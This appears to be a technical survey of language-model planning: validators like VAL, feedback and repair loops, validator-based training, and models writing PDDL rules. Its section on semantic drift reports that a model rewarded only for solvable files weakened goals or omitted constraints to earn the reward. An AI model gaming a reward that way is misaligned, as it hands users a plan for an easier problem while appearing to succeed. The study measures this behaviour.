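OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so Valmeekam and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from checking rather than from better first drafts. The tests of Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning mode off and on show more clearly that reasoning itself helps, but they don't separate checking from planning either.

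Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) at J.P. Morgan tested plan checking separately from planning in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*. They gave models finished plans from PlanBench and asked whether each was valid. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time. It rejected 32% of the valid plans but accepted about 3% of the invalid ones. GPT-5, even at low reasoning effort, was right 99.6% of the time and accepted about 0.5% of the invalid plans.

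This is much better than GPT-4's record, although the two studies used different sets of plans. PlanBench is also older than GPT-5, so the faulty plans were not GPT-5's own, and the result doesn't measure how well GPT-5 would catch errors that come from its own misunderstanding of a rule.

### A second model as judge

In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) used one model to judge household plans and another to revise them. The 100 plans were records of people controlling a simulated robot. Human annotators had marked the unnecessary, contradictory and missing actions.

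In a single pass, OpenAI's o4-mini found 80% of the marked errors, and 93% of what it flagged was correct. DeepSeek-R1 flagged nothing falsely but found only 68%. With repeated rounds of judging and revising, Gemini 2.5 found up to 89%, and nearly everything it flagged was correct. DeepSeek-R1 did not exceed 68% with any partner.

Many of these errors were pointless steps that broke no rule, such as picking up a remote control while cooking. Spotting them takes common sense more than careful tracking of preconditions. The judges also objected to some useful steps, such as picking up a plate for a second time while setting a table.

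In 96.5% of cases, the process settled within three rounds, meaning that the judge found no more errors. Because the judge misses a fifth of the errors, these plans may still contain some.

### Stating the goal first

Checking in words can also help with unstated constraints, if it leads the model to notice them. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the car wash question. With no special instructions, the model recommended walking in all 20 runs. When the prompt told it to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order (the STAR format), it recommended driving in 17 of 20 runs.

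The "task" line seems to have made the difference. In all 17 correct answers, this line was mainly about getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong answers it was about the person. When the model was told where the car was parked but wasn't given the STAR format, it produced only six correct answers (30%), so it often didn't use the relevant fact even when it had it.

The STAR format was much less effective inside a longer prompt. In the follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 runs of a final check with the short STAR prompt. Jo then put the same four steps into an interview-coaching app's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long. The model was right in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

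Jo suggests that instructions such as "Lead with specifics" made the model answer before it reasoned. In one informal trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the steps, and ended by recommending driving. This fits Jo's explanation, but the long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and aim for 30 to 60 words. Jo did not remove these instructions one at a time, so any of them could have contributed.

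These studies provide little evidence about reasoning in general. Repeating one question 20 times measures how consistently a model answers that question, not how well a prompt works on other questions. Even for this question, 17 correct answers out of 20 give a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 97%. There was also no paired question for which walking was the right answer, so the format may have made the model favour driving. The follow-up did not test Sonnet 4.6 without the STAR format, so its perfect score may be partly due to the newer model.

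### What a verdict in words can certify

Checking in words is most useful when the rules are explicit, the plan is short and the model tests each precondition before giving a verdict. It can then make accepted plans much more reliable. If 90% of a model's drafts are valid and its checker has GPT-5's error rates on PlanBench, then by the formula above about one accepted plan in 1,800 would be invalid, which would be good enough for many everyday tasks.

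However, this error rate guarantees nothing about any particular plan, and it applies only to plans like the ones tested. It is likely to be higher for longer plans, which give the checker more chances to make a mistake, and when the planner and the checker misunderstand the same rule.

Rejecting a plan doesn't show that the problem is impossible. To show that, a checker would also have to rule out every other plan, which requires the same large search that makes planning look harder than checking.

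Measuring the error rate also requires a separate way to check which plans are valid. Bohnet and colleagues could tell how often Gemini's self-critique worked only because they ran its final plans through a PDDL validator.

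## What can a checker outside the language model guarantee?

A language model that checks a plan in words can be wrong about any step. A validator computes whether the plan follows the formal rules, so its verdict on those rules is correct as long as the program has no bugs. Whether the verdict is also right about the real world depends on the information that people or other programs give the validator.

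### How a validator checks a plan

The usual validator for PDDL is VAL, which Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox published in 2004. It reads the domain file, the task file and a plan. For a domain as simple as Blocksworld, the procedure is:

1. Load the initial state from the task file and make it the current state.
2. Look up the next action in the domain file and replace its variables with the plan's objects, so that (pick-up ?b) becomes (pick-up A).
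3. Test whether each precondition is in the current state. If any is missing, stop and report the step, the action and the missing facts.
4. Otherwise, apply the effects by deleting the facts that the action makes false and adding the facts that it makes true. The result is the new current state.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the plan ends.
6. Test whether the final state contains every goal fact. Accept the plan if it does, and report the missing facts if it doesn't.

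Take the failing plan for the three-block problem: pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. The first two actions pass, which leaves this state:

```
(on-table A) (on C A) (on B C) (clear B) (hand-empty)
```

Picking up A requires (on-table A), (clear A) and (hand-empty). The second fact is missing, so the validator stops and returns a message like this:

```
Plan invalid.
Step 3: (pick-up A)
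Unmet precondition: (clear A)
```

It never tests the fourth action.

### What acceptance guarantees

A plan that a validator accepts is valid, whoever or whatever wrote it, even if nearly all of the other drafts are bad.

A checker guarantees only that no plan it accepts breaks the encoded rules when the plan starts from the encoded state. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes such a plan as "guaranteed correct by its model", where "model" means the formal description of the domain. This guarantee doesn't cover several things a user might expect.

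A checker cannot guarantee that the system will find a plan. If the language model never proposes a valid one, the checker rejects every draft.

The starting state given to the validator may also be wrong. Suppose a robot's camera system records C as being on the table when it is really on A. Starting from that mistaken state, all four steps of the failing plan are legal and build the right tower, so the validator accepts the plan. The robot then reaches for A while C is still on top of it.

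The encoded rules also may not match the world. If block A is too heavy for the gripper and the domain file doesn't mention weight, the validator will accept a plan to lift the block.

Translation can introduce errors too. When a model writes its plan in ordinary language, the plan has to be converted into PDDL before a validator can check it. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o mini to convert o1's plans. A conversion mistake could make the validator reject a good plan or accept one that differs from what the user reads. The guarantee covers only the converted plan, so a system should carry out that version.

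### Rejecting a plan and asking again

The simplest way to use a validator is to discard any plan it rejects, so that the user gets either a valid plan or none. A system can also send the error message back to the language model and ask for another draft.

Kambhampati and colleagues call their general version of this loop LLM-Modulo. The language model proposes a plan, and critics examine it. Hard critics check matters with a definite answer, such as preconditions, timing and budgets. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and can be language models because the guarantee doesn't depend on them. A controller combines the criticisms into the next prompt. The loop returns a plan only after every hard critic accepts it.

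Valmeekam and colleagues had already tested a simple form of this loop in 2023, with GPT-4 as the planner and VAL as the only critic. In each of three domains, they chose 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed and allowed up to 15 rounds of feedback.

| Domain | GPT-4's first-attempt success on the full problem set | Failed problems solved with feedback | Average rounds when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
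| Blocksworld | 34% | 41 of 50 (82%) | 3.7 |
| Logistics | 14% | 35 of 50 (70%) | 3.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 5 of 50 (10%) | 7.0 |

The 82% success rate in Blocksworld covers only problems that GPT-4 had already failed, though Kambhampati and colleagues later summarised it as performance improving to 82%. If the 50 problems were typical of GPT-4's failures, the loop would solve about 88% of the whole set (34% + 0.82 × 66%). This is close to the 87% that Stechly and colleagues found when a perfect checker guided GPT-4.

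The checker's feedback seems to help more than extra attempts alone, since the model solved only 68% of the problems in Stechly and colleagues' tests when it made 15 fresh attempts without feedback.

GPT-4 could still be slow to use the messages. In one Blocksworld exchange, it wrote three drafts in a row that stacked another block on the yellow block and then tried to pick up the yellow one, even though the message included the unmet condition each time. Its next draft was legal but missed the goal, and the one after that was valid.

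In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 received a problem that can be solved in four steps. It wrote six illegal plans, then wrongly declared the problem impossible and repeated that claim until the rounds ran out. The validator could report which fact was missing, but not which actions would make it true.

Each message also covers only the first illegal step. In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) found that, on average, only the first 2.65 actions of a language model's plan could be executed, while a classical planner's plans averaged 8.4 actions. Most of a typical draft therefore goes unchecked, and fixing the reported step may reveal another error later in the plan. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that critics could list every error in a plan, but for preconditions this would require guessing the state that would have followed the illegal step.

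The loop can combine critics that check very different things. Kambhampati and colleagues applied it to travel planning, with separate programs to check requirements such as the budget and the variety of attractions. Up to ten rounds of feedback raised success about sixfold, but from a low base, since the best prompting methods had succeeded only 0.7% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Blocking an illegal action before it happens

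An agent that acts one step at a time can run the precondition test before each action. If the test fails, the system blocks the action and prompts the model for another. Alternatively, the system can compute all the legal actions in the current state and restrict the model to those.

Kambhampati and colleagues cite SayCan, a 2022 robot system, as an early example of filtering a language model's choices. SayCan's filter uses learned estimates of whether an action will succeed, so it makes impossible actions less likely but can still let some through. A formal precondition test rules out illegal actions, as long as the recorded state is correct.

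Blocking has one advantage over checking a finished plan: it can use the latest observation. If someone puts a block on A after the robot has started work, a plan that a validator accepted beforehand may no longer be legal, but a checker with a new observation of the table can stop the robot from trying to lift A.

The disadvantage of blocking illegal actions one at a time is that a plan can still reach a dead end. In Floortile, a robot can paint every tile around itself and then have nowhere to go, since it may not drive onto a painted tile. Every action passes the test, but the robot can't finish the pattern. A validator given the complete plan would reject it before the robot painted anything.

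Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ended a run at its first illegal action. If they had blocked the action and let the run continue, the agents would have had another chance, but some of those runs might still not have reached the goal.

### Repairing the plan

Some errors can be corrected using only the information in the error itself. If a robot tries to grasp a cup that is out of reach, it needs to go to the cup first, and a program can insert that step without consulting a language model.

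In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues used LPG, a classical planner that starts from a draft and removes its flaws one at a time, to repair GPT-4's plans. Every plan LPG produced from these drafts was valid. In Blocksworld, LPG took 8.9 search steps on average, compared with 15.8 when it started from an empty plan. In Logistics, the averages were 51.3 and 77.5, counting only the 179 of 200 problems on which the search found a plan within 550 steps. GPT-4's drafts did not reduce the number of search steps in Mystery Blocksworld. The repaired plans tended to be longer than those LPG found by itself, averaging 10.8 actions instead of 8.5 in Blocksworld.

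*GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applies mechanical repair to household robots. The system, released in September 2026, keeps a graph of the rooms, the objects and the robot. Links record facts such as "the potato is inside the fridge", and labels record whether something is open, switched on, cooked or washed. The robot has nine actions, including going to an object, grasping it, opening a container and switching on an appliance.

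If G is the graph and a is an action, the system predicts the next graph with this rule:

f(G, a) = eff_a(G) if pre_a(G) holds, and ⊥ otherwise

Here pre_a stands for the action's preconditions, eff_a applies its effects, and ⊥ marks an illegal step. The preconditions require that the robot is near the object, the object allows the action, the gripper is free or holding the right thing, and any container around the object is open. GAVEL also requires the robot to close any container it has opened and to switch off dangerous appliances.

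When a step fails, a repair program inserts the actions needed to satisfy the violated condition. For example, if the plan grasps a potato inside a closed fridge, the program adds going to the fridge and opening it. The program then rechecks the plan from the beginning, because one repair can expose or create another problem. It stops if an edit produces a version it has already tried. Only errors with no mechanical repair go back to the language model, which can write up to five drafts.

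The first test used 100 household tasks in simulation, with reference plans averaging 12.2 actions. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | One unchecked plan | Error messages, no repair | Repair, no error messages | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.8 | 55.4 | 67.7 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 91.8 |

Repair alone, which calls the model only once, did as well as repeated prompting for the larger model and better for the smaller one. Qwen3-8B needed an average of 1.5 calls with the two methods combined, and 2.7 with error messages alone.

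GAVEL also helped stronger models. On 100 instructions that each combined several tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 24.6% of the time alone and 99.2% with GAVEL. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 38.6% to 99.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol's average planning time stayed at 16.5 seconds, so the repair program probably made nearly all the corrections without calling the model again. This suggests that most errors were simple omissions, such as not going to an object before grasping it or not closing a fridge. The low scores without GAVEL may therefore make these models look worse at household planning than they are.

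The remaining failures mostly arose before planning began. In a larger test of 500 instructions, Qwen3-8B with GAVEL failed 38 times. In 21 of those cases, the system failed to identify the right objects in the instruction, an error that a check against the graph can't correct. Only five of the failures were plans that could not be executed.

The graph can also be wrong about the room. GAVEL keeps the robot's recorded graph separate from the true state of the house and predicts where unseen objects are likely to be. The room it ranked most probable was correct only 47% of the time, so it tracks several possibilities and updates them as the robot searches. The graph also lacks detailed geometry, so a plan can pass every check even if a bottle blocks the robot's arm.

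Repair works less well when it ignores why the plan failed. Armony and colleagues tried changes such as swapping object names throughout a plan or reordering its actions, then used a classical planner for a recovery step. This raised success only from 21.9% to 27.5%, even though the program could compare its attempts with a correct plan that another planner had already found.

### Training with a validator

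A validator can also help train a model. In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) first trained Llama-3-8B on correct and incorrect plans, with explanations of why each action was or wasn't legal. The model then wrote its own plans, giving the state before and after every action. VAL checked each transition, and the researchers used its feedback to train the model further, first on the individual transitions and then on the complete plans.

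The experiment compared two kinds of feedback. One reported only whether an action was valid, while the other also identified the failed precondition or the wrong effect. The table shows the percentage of 100 test problems solved in each domain, without help from VAL during the test.

| Training | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 1 | 11 |
| Explained examples only | 78 | 32 | 23 |
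| Examples, then valid-or-invalid feedback | 89 | 49 | 72 |
| Examples, then detailed feedback | 94 | 64 | 79 |

Detailed feedback helped most in Mystery Blocksworld, where a model that misunderstands a rule can't fall back on familiar names. Verma and colleagues interpret the gains in all three domains as evidence that the method generalises, but such gains show transfer only if the training left out the domain being tested.

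A stricter test had a much worse result. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on plans from ten competition domains. One version then learned by reinforcement, with rewards based on VAL's verdict:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid plan | +1 |
| Well-formed plan that misses the goal | +0.1 |
| Unmet precondition | −0.1 |
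| Syntax error or other failure | 0 |

This version solved 78% of new problems from the ten training domains, compared with 83% for a version that only imitated a planner's solutions. Neither version solved any of the 500 problems from two domains absent from training.

When the researchers inspected the plans for the new domains, they found that the models mostly went round in loops or wandered without approaching the goal. Relatively few preconditions were unmet, so illegal steps were not the main reason for the failures. The version trained only by imitation also wandered, so the wandering does not seem to come from the reward for well-formed plans that miss the goal. Oddly, the reward scheme scores an unreadable plan higher than a readable one with an illegal step.

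Validators can also help train models that judge reasoning. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, April 2026) used PDDL to label about a million steps automatically. An illegal action scores 0. A legal action scores 0.25 if it makes the goal unreachable, 0.5 if the best plan afterwards has to return to an earlier state, 0.75 if it is merely inefficient, and 1 if it belongs to a shortest plan. At the start of the three-block problem, picking up A scores 0, picking up B scores 0.5 because the hand has to put it down again, and unstacking C from A scores 1.

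The researchers kept one domain, Rooms, out of the training data. Before training, one existing judge model found the first error in only 9.5% of the faulty sequences in Rooms. After training on the new data, it found 83.1% of them and correctly passed 98.9% of the sequences without errors. Its overall score (F1) rose from 17.3 to 90.3. This shows that the training carried over to new rules, but because the sentences in all the domains came from similar templates, the test didn't measure whether it would carry over to a new style of writing.

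The same model improved less on ordinary reasoning. Its average F1 score rose from 28.2 to 31.8 on questions about science, medicine and logic, and from 73.5 to 73.6 on a mathematics test.

These two studies suggest that the ability to check rules transfers to new domains more easily than the ability to find a way to the goal. But the trained model doesn't come with the formal guarantee. Even the improved judge missed the first error in about one in six faulty sequences, although a program had calculated its planning labels exactly. A trained planner or judge still needs a validator if every accepted plan has to follow the rules.

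### Why not use a classical planner directly?

Checking a plan takes less work than finding one, but classical planners can find plans very quickly for many problems. In Valmeekam and colleagues' tests of o1-preview, the planner Fast Downward solved all 600 Blocksworld problems in an average of 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview took about 40 seconds per problem. On Mystery Blocksworld, the planner was just as fast and again solved every problem, while o1-preview took 83 seconds per problem and solved about half. Adding a validator to o1-preview would have made its accepted plans reliable, but the system would still have been hundreds of times slower than the planner.

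Repeated prompting adds to the cost. The 2023 experiment with GPT-4 cost $149 for 150 problems, or about a dollar each. LPG needed fewer search steps when it started from GPT-4's drafts, but its search was already so short that the saving probably didn't cover the cost of the drafts.

A PDDL validator needs the same domain and task files as a classical planner, so anyone who can run the validator can often run a planner too. A planner that searches exhaustively can also prove that a problem has no solution. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a conventional solver can be orders of magnitude more efficient where it applies.

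Proponents of LLM-Modulo base their case on problems that have no formal model for a classical planner to search. A travel plan, for example, may have to satisfy a budget, a timetable and a traveller's tastes, and it is often easier to write a separate check for each than one formal problem that covers them all. A simulator can also test a plan when nobody has written the rules in PDDL. Language models also sometimes find plans that classical planners miss within their time limits, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Childsnack and Spanner. For such problems, a system could run both a classical planner and a language model, and use a validator to check the language model's plans.

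Before a planner can run, someone or something has to write the formal description, which adds to the time the planner itself takes. In *SokoBench* (2026), language models wrote task files for Sokoban puzzles, a parser checked the files, and a classical planner solved the puzzles. This was considerably slower than letting the models reason by themselves.

GAVEL's results don't show whether planning its household tasks required a language model. A comparison system without a language model planned from the differences between the current graph and the goal graph, and completed 60.2% of the 500 instructions. It failed on every instruction that required an appliance, because the difference between a dirty plate and a washed one doesn't indicate that the robot should run the dishwasher. But GAVEL's rules include the effects of running appliances, so a classical planner with those rules could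 in principle have found the dishwasher step by search. The experiments did not include such a planner.

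## Who writes the rules that the checker enforces?

A validator and a classical planner both need a formal description of the problem, but most people describe their problems in prose, so somebody has to turn the prose into preconditions and effects. Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (2024), in *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*, estimate that writing a domain from scratch takes a person hours. A language model can write a draft in minutes, but if the draft contains a wrong rule, the planner and the validator will both enforce it.

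### From a description to a plan

Researchers call a language model in this role a formalizer. The process has four steps:

1. A user describes the situation, the possible actions and the goal in ordinary language.
2. The model translates the description into a PDDL domain file and task file.
3. A classical planner searches for a plan that follows these files.
4. The system turns the plan back into ordinary language or into commands for a robot.

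The planner tracks the state through a long plan, so the model doesn't have to. In *LLM+P*, the early version by Liu and colleagues, the model wrote only the task file, and an expert supplied the rules. The expert's file already included the rule that filling a glass requires a free hand, which helps explain why the method did so well on Barman.

Later systems have the model write both files, so it can make the same mistake in the rules that it would otherwise have made in the plan.

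### A precondition that nobody mentions

Suppose a user writes that a robot picks blocks up from the table, stacks them, and can hold only one at a time. Most people would assume that the robot can't pick up a block while another is on top of it, so the user doesn't mention it. The model then writes this action:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (on-table ?b) (hand-empty))
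  :effect (and (holding ?b)
               (not (on-table ?b)) (not (clear ?b))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

The only mistake is the missing precondition (clear ?b). In the three-block problem, C is on A and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. With these rules, a planner that looks for the shortest plan will return one with four steps, such as the familiar failing plan: pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B.

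The shortest valid plan under the intended rules has six steps, so this four-step plan must be illegal. It picks up A while C is on top of it. The faulty rule allows this because it requires only that A is on the table and the hand is empty. Both goal facts also hold at the end, so a validator that uses the same domain file accepts the plan. A language model might have written the same illegal plan directly, but now the plan has passed a formal check.

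Rules that are too loose still produce a plan that looks finished, so mistakes that make the rules too strict are easier to notice. For example, if the model doesn't list C as clear in the initial state, the hand can't unstack C or put anything on it, and the planner reports that no plan exists.

### What models get wrong

Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, had models write complete PDDL files from descriptions that ranged from formulaic to natural. The most formulaic version listed every precondition, including that the block must be clear, while the most natural said only that the arm could move the top block of a stack. Models often failed to infer that a top block is clear and left that fact out, which led to unsolvable files or wrong plans. Huang and Zhang compared description styles in two domains, and results were worse with more natural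 descriptions in both.

With formulaic descriptions, GPT-4o wrote solvable files for 64 of 100 Blocksworld problems, and 60 of the resulting plans were valid under the correct rules, which the model never saw. It solved only 33 when it planned directly. With meaningless names, it solved 70 problems as a formalizer and none as a planner. A formalizer doesn't need familiar names if the description states every rule, because it only has to put each name in the right place. Even with such descriptions, all the models scored close to zero on Barman, and the reasoning model o3-mini did not share GPT-4o's advantage as a formalizer.

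In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that such results may overstate success, because standard benchmark descriptions often correspond one-to-one to the PDDL. They wrote short, natural descriptions that expand into very large PDDL files, and found that formalizers sometimes failed as the problems grew. Results improved when the model instead wrote a program to generate the PDDL.

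Models also omit rules for household tasks. In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked 18 models to write the preconditions and effects of actions in two household simulators. The models tended to leave out preconditions about the state of objects and to add false effects on that state. Both errors make the rules too loose. With spatial relations, the models made the opposite errors, adding unnecessary preconditions and leaving out effects.

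A planner's success in finding a plan is weak evidence that the rules are right. In the VirtualHome simulator, a planner using rules written by Gemini 1.5 Pro found plans for 91.9% of tasks, the highest rate for any model, but those rules matched the experts' with an F1 score of 34.1 out of 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rules matched best, at 48.9, but the planner found plans with them for 80.5% of tasks. Low F1 scores don't necessarily mean that the rules were wrong, because the score measures how closely their written forms match, and the same rule can be written in more than one way.

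Some errors in translating goals came from everyday language. For the task of serving a meal, every model generated the goal of having the chicken on the table, when the correct goal was to have it on a plate. Li and colleagues point out that people commonly say "put the chicken on the table" without mentioning the plate.

In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (August 2026) measured how often solvable files describe a different problem from the one in the prose, a mismatch they call semantic drift. The table shows averages over four planning domains.

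| System | Files with which a planner found a plan | Files that were solvable and faithful to the task | Share of solvable files with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o prompted in the style of LLM+P | 35.5% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| Model trained only on whether a planner found a plan | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Model trained to write, judge and repair PDDL | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

Training that rewarded only solvable files produced more solvable files but fewer faithful ones. A model can earn that reward by making the problem easier. In the second row, 38% of the files with drift had a weakened goal and 15% omitted a constraint.

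It isn't clear why the third system had so little drift. Its judging role also learned only from whether a planner succeeded, so it got no direct feedback on which files were faithful. Zhang and colleagues argue that sharing most of one model's parameters among the three roles leaves less room for such shortcuts. However, their results without the judge are inconsistent. On Mystery Blocksworld, one table gives 13% faithful success and another gives no success at all.

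*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), also from August 2026, introduces an agent of the same name that writes PDDL, runs a planner and edits the files until it accepts the result. The test descriptions name the actions but not their preconditions and effects, which the model must work out. A separate simulator with the correct rules then runs each plan. The table shows the number of problems solved with DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model. Ring and Peg is one of the four test domains.

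| Method | All 106 problems | Ring and Peg (30 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 95 | 28 |
| PDDLCoder without plan review | 73 | 12 |
| Planning directly, step by step | 79 | 29 |
| NL2Plan, an earlier formalizer | 48 | 10 |

In Ring and Peg, a robot moves coloured rings between pegs. The description omits the restriction that the robot can't take a ring from underneath another. Without plan review, PDDLCoder often left this restriction out of the preconditions it wrote, so its rules allowed the move. The same model followed the restriction in at least 29 of 30 problems when it planned directly, so it could evidently take it into account.

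Plan review fixed most of these cases. In a second call, the model gets the original description and the proposed plan, but not the PDDL, and checks for steps that make no sense. The agent then corrects the rules. This depends on a capable reviewer. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, the agent produced plans for 96 of the 106 problems, but 31 of those plans failed in the simulator. Laule and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

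The choice of formal language also affects how easily a model can leave something out. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) compares two ways to describe tasks whose steps can overlap in time. In a version of PDDL, the model needs several linked facts to state that one step must follow another. If it omits one, the planner can still find a plan, but that plan may skip required actions. With CP-SAT, a constraint solver, the model can state the order directly as a relation between start times. At problem size 100, three of four models got more than 94% of plans right with CP-SAT, while all four did very badly with PDDL beyond size 70.

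### Testing the rules against plans

The simplest tests check the files for contradictions. Smirnov and colleagues used a program to check GPT-4's drafts for errors such as undeclared parameters or goal facts that no action can bring about. The program sent the errors back to GPT-4 with suggested fixes, and a planner then tested whether the goal was reachable. For three simple domains, the planner always found a plan. For Tyreworld, the drafts contained 92 to 162 errors, and only one of five runs ended with a reachable goal.

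These checks would not catch the faulty pick-up action. Its files are consistent and the goal is reachable, which is exactly the problem.

Example plans provide a stronger test. A user lists some plans that should work and some that should fail, and a validator runs them under the draft rules. Plans that should work can't reveal a missing precondition, because removing a precondition never makes a legal plan illegal. To reveal the fault in the block example, the user has to specify that the four-step plan should fail at its third step.

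A forbidden plan isn't enough to identify the right repair either. Restoring the precondition (clear ?b) makes the four-step plan fail at the right place, but so does deleting the effect that leaves the hand empty after stacking a block, because the hand is then never free to pick up A. The valid six-step plan shows that the second repair is wrong, since the hand would not be free to pick up A in that plan either.

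Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, score model-written rules in both directions. Let P be a set of plans that a planner finds under the correct rules, and P′ a set that it finds under the model's rules. Then

score = ½ × (share of P valid under the model's rules + share of P′ valid under the correct rules)

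A low first share suggests that the model's rules are too strict, and a low second share suggests that they are too loose. With the faulty pick-up action, the first share is 100%. If 4 of 10 plans found under the faulty rules pick up a covered block, the second share is 60% and the score is 80%.

Across eight domains, GPT-5 mini scored 54% on average without feedback. The most effective feedback, which used landmarks, raised the average to 72%. A landmark is an action that every valid plan must include, or a set of actions of which it must include at least one. In the three-block problem, unstacking C from A is a landmark, so rules that allow a plan without it are too loose.

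When the feedback combined landmarks with example plans, GPT-5 mini wrote rules with a perfect score at least once in every domain, but in only 34 of 160 attempts. Calculating the score requires the correct rules, so a user without them could not use it to identify those attempts. The landmarks and example plans also came from the correct rules, so that user would need another source for them.

### Repairing faulty rules

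*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) tests whether models can repair faulty rules. It uses 12 competition domains in which earlier researchers had randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. A repair had to make every allowed plan work and every forbidden plan fail at a specified step. In the table, the F1 score measures how closely the repairs matched the changes needed to restore the original rules, with 1 as a perfect match.

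| Method | F1 score | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic repair program | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, given only the faulty rules | 0.87 | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, given the rules and the test plans | 0.82 | 92% |

The symbolic program finds the smallest set of changes that passes every test. It ignores what the names mean and chooses arbitrarily between sets of the same size, so it often makes changes that the original author would not have wanted. The language models were better at guessing what the author intended but couldn't guarantee that the tests would pass. On one domain, Thoughtful, both models' repairs passed only 6% of the tests.

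Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher propose using a language model to rank possible repairs and a symbolic program to make sure the chosen repair passes every test. They haven't yet built this system. They also warn that the models may have seen the original domains in training, because the benchmark is public.

### Learning rules from failed actions

A robot can also discover a missing precondition by trying an action and failing. *PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, tested mostly in simulation, that starts with a language model's guesses about preconditions and effects. When an action fails, the model suggests which precondition was unmet and revises the rules. The system then writes a new domain file and repeats the process until a plan works.

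Because the model's explanations may be wrong, the system gives each proposed condition a degree of belief and includes it in the next domain file with that probability. A new condition normally starts at 1. The belief falls to 0.8 if the model leaves the condition out of the next revision, and to 0.66 if the model proposes the opposite condition.

Rules that are mostly right can still be useless for planning. In ALFRED, a simulated household, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote rules in a single attempt with F1 scores of 71 and 76 out of 100, but plans made with those rules never succeeded. PSALM-V reached an F1 score of 91, and its plans succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 37% when Claude planned directly. Without explanations of failures, PSALM-V's F1 score fell to 64.

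This method works only for rules that the world enforces. In Floortile, nothing would stop a real robot from driving over a wet tile and ruining the paint, so it might never learn that the problem forbids this. Trying illegal actions can also be expensive or dangerous outside a simulator.

### Common sense as a source of rules

A language model's knowledge of what words usually mean can help when rules are missing. GLM 5.2 identified most of the planted errors from the faulty rules alone, because names such as "pick-up" suggest what an action should require. This works only if the names are accurate, so Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher left out a domain with deliberately misleading names.

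Language models can also supply facts that people find too obvious to state. In *LLM+AL* (2025), a model reads a puzzle about crossing a river and adds that a crossing changes the boat's location. A formal reasoner then uses this statement along with the puzzle's explicit rules.

Bachner and Gamliel (2025), in *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, argue for using models this way with robots. Formal descriptions often omit conditions, such as that a container must be upright before the robot pours from it. Their system runs a classical planner first. If the planner finds no plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks for a gap in the rules. If the planner finds a plan, Claude checks it for violations of common sense.

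In one example, the researchers deleted the action that starts a microwave. The planner correctly reported that it could not heat the soup, and Claude identified the missing action. In another, the planner produced a seven-step plan to take a beer from the fridge, open it and put it on the table, but the plan left the fridge open. Claude added a step to close it. The first example involves a missing action and the second an unstated goal, so they don't show how reliably Claude finds missing preconditions.

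Whether a system keeps the planner's guarantee depends on how it uses such suggestions. In the fridge example, Claude rewrote the plan itself, and the published procedure returns the rewritten plan without checking it again. Bachner and Gamliel also tried adding a closed fridge to the problem as an optional goal with a small reward. The planner then produced the eight-step plan itself, so every step still followed the formal rules.

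Suggested effects carry more risk than suggested preconditions, because a wrong effect may lead a planner to return a plan that doesn't work, while a wrong precondition may make it miss a valid plan. *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (2023) describes a robot planner that queries a language model for new effects when it can't find a plan. The robot might learn, for instance, that a chopping board can hold a steak.

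A person can review the suggestions before the planner uses them. Smirnov and colleagues found that correcting sampled GPT-4 drafts by hand took a few minutes. But a reviewer may overlook a missing precondition for the same reason the user never mentioned it, because it seems too obvious to state. It may help to also show the reviewer a plan made with the draft rules, because a robot picking up block A with C on top of it is easier to notice than a missing (clear ?b).
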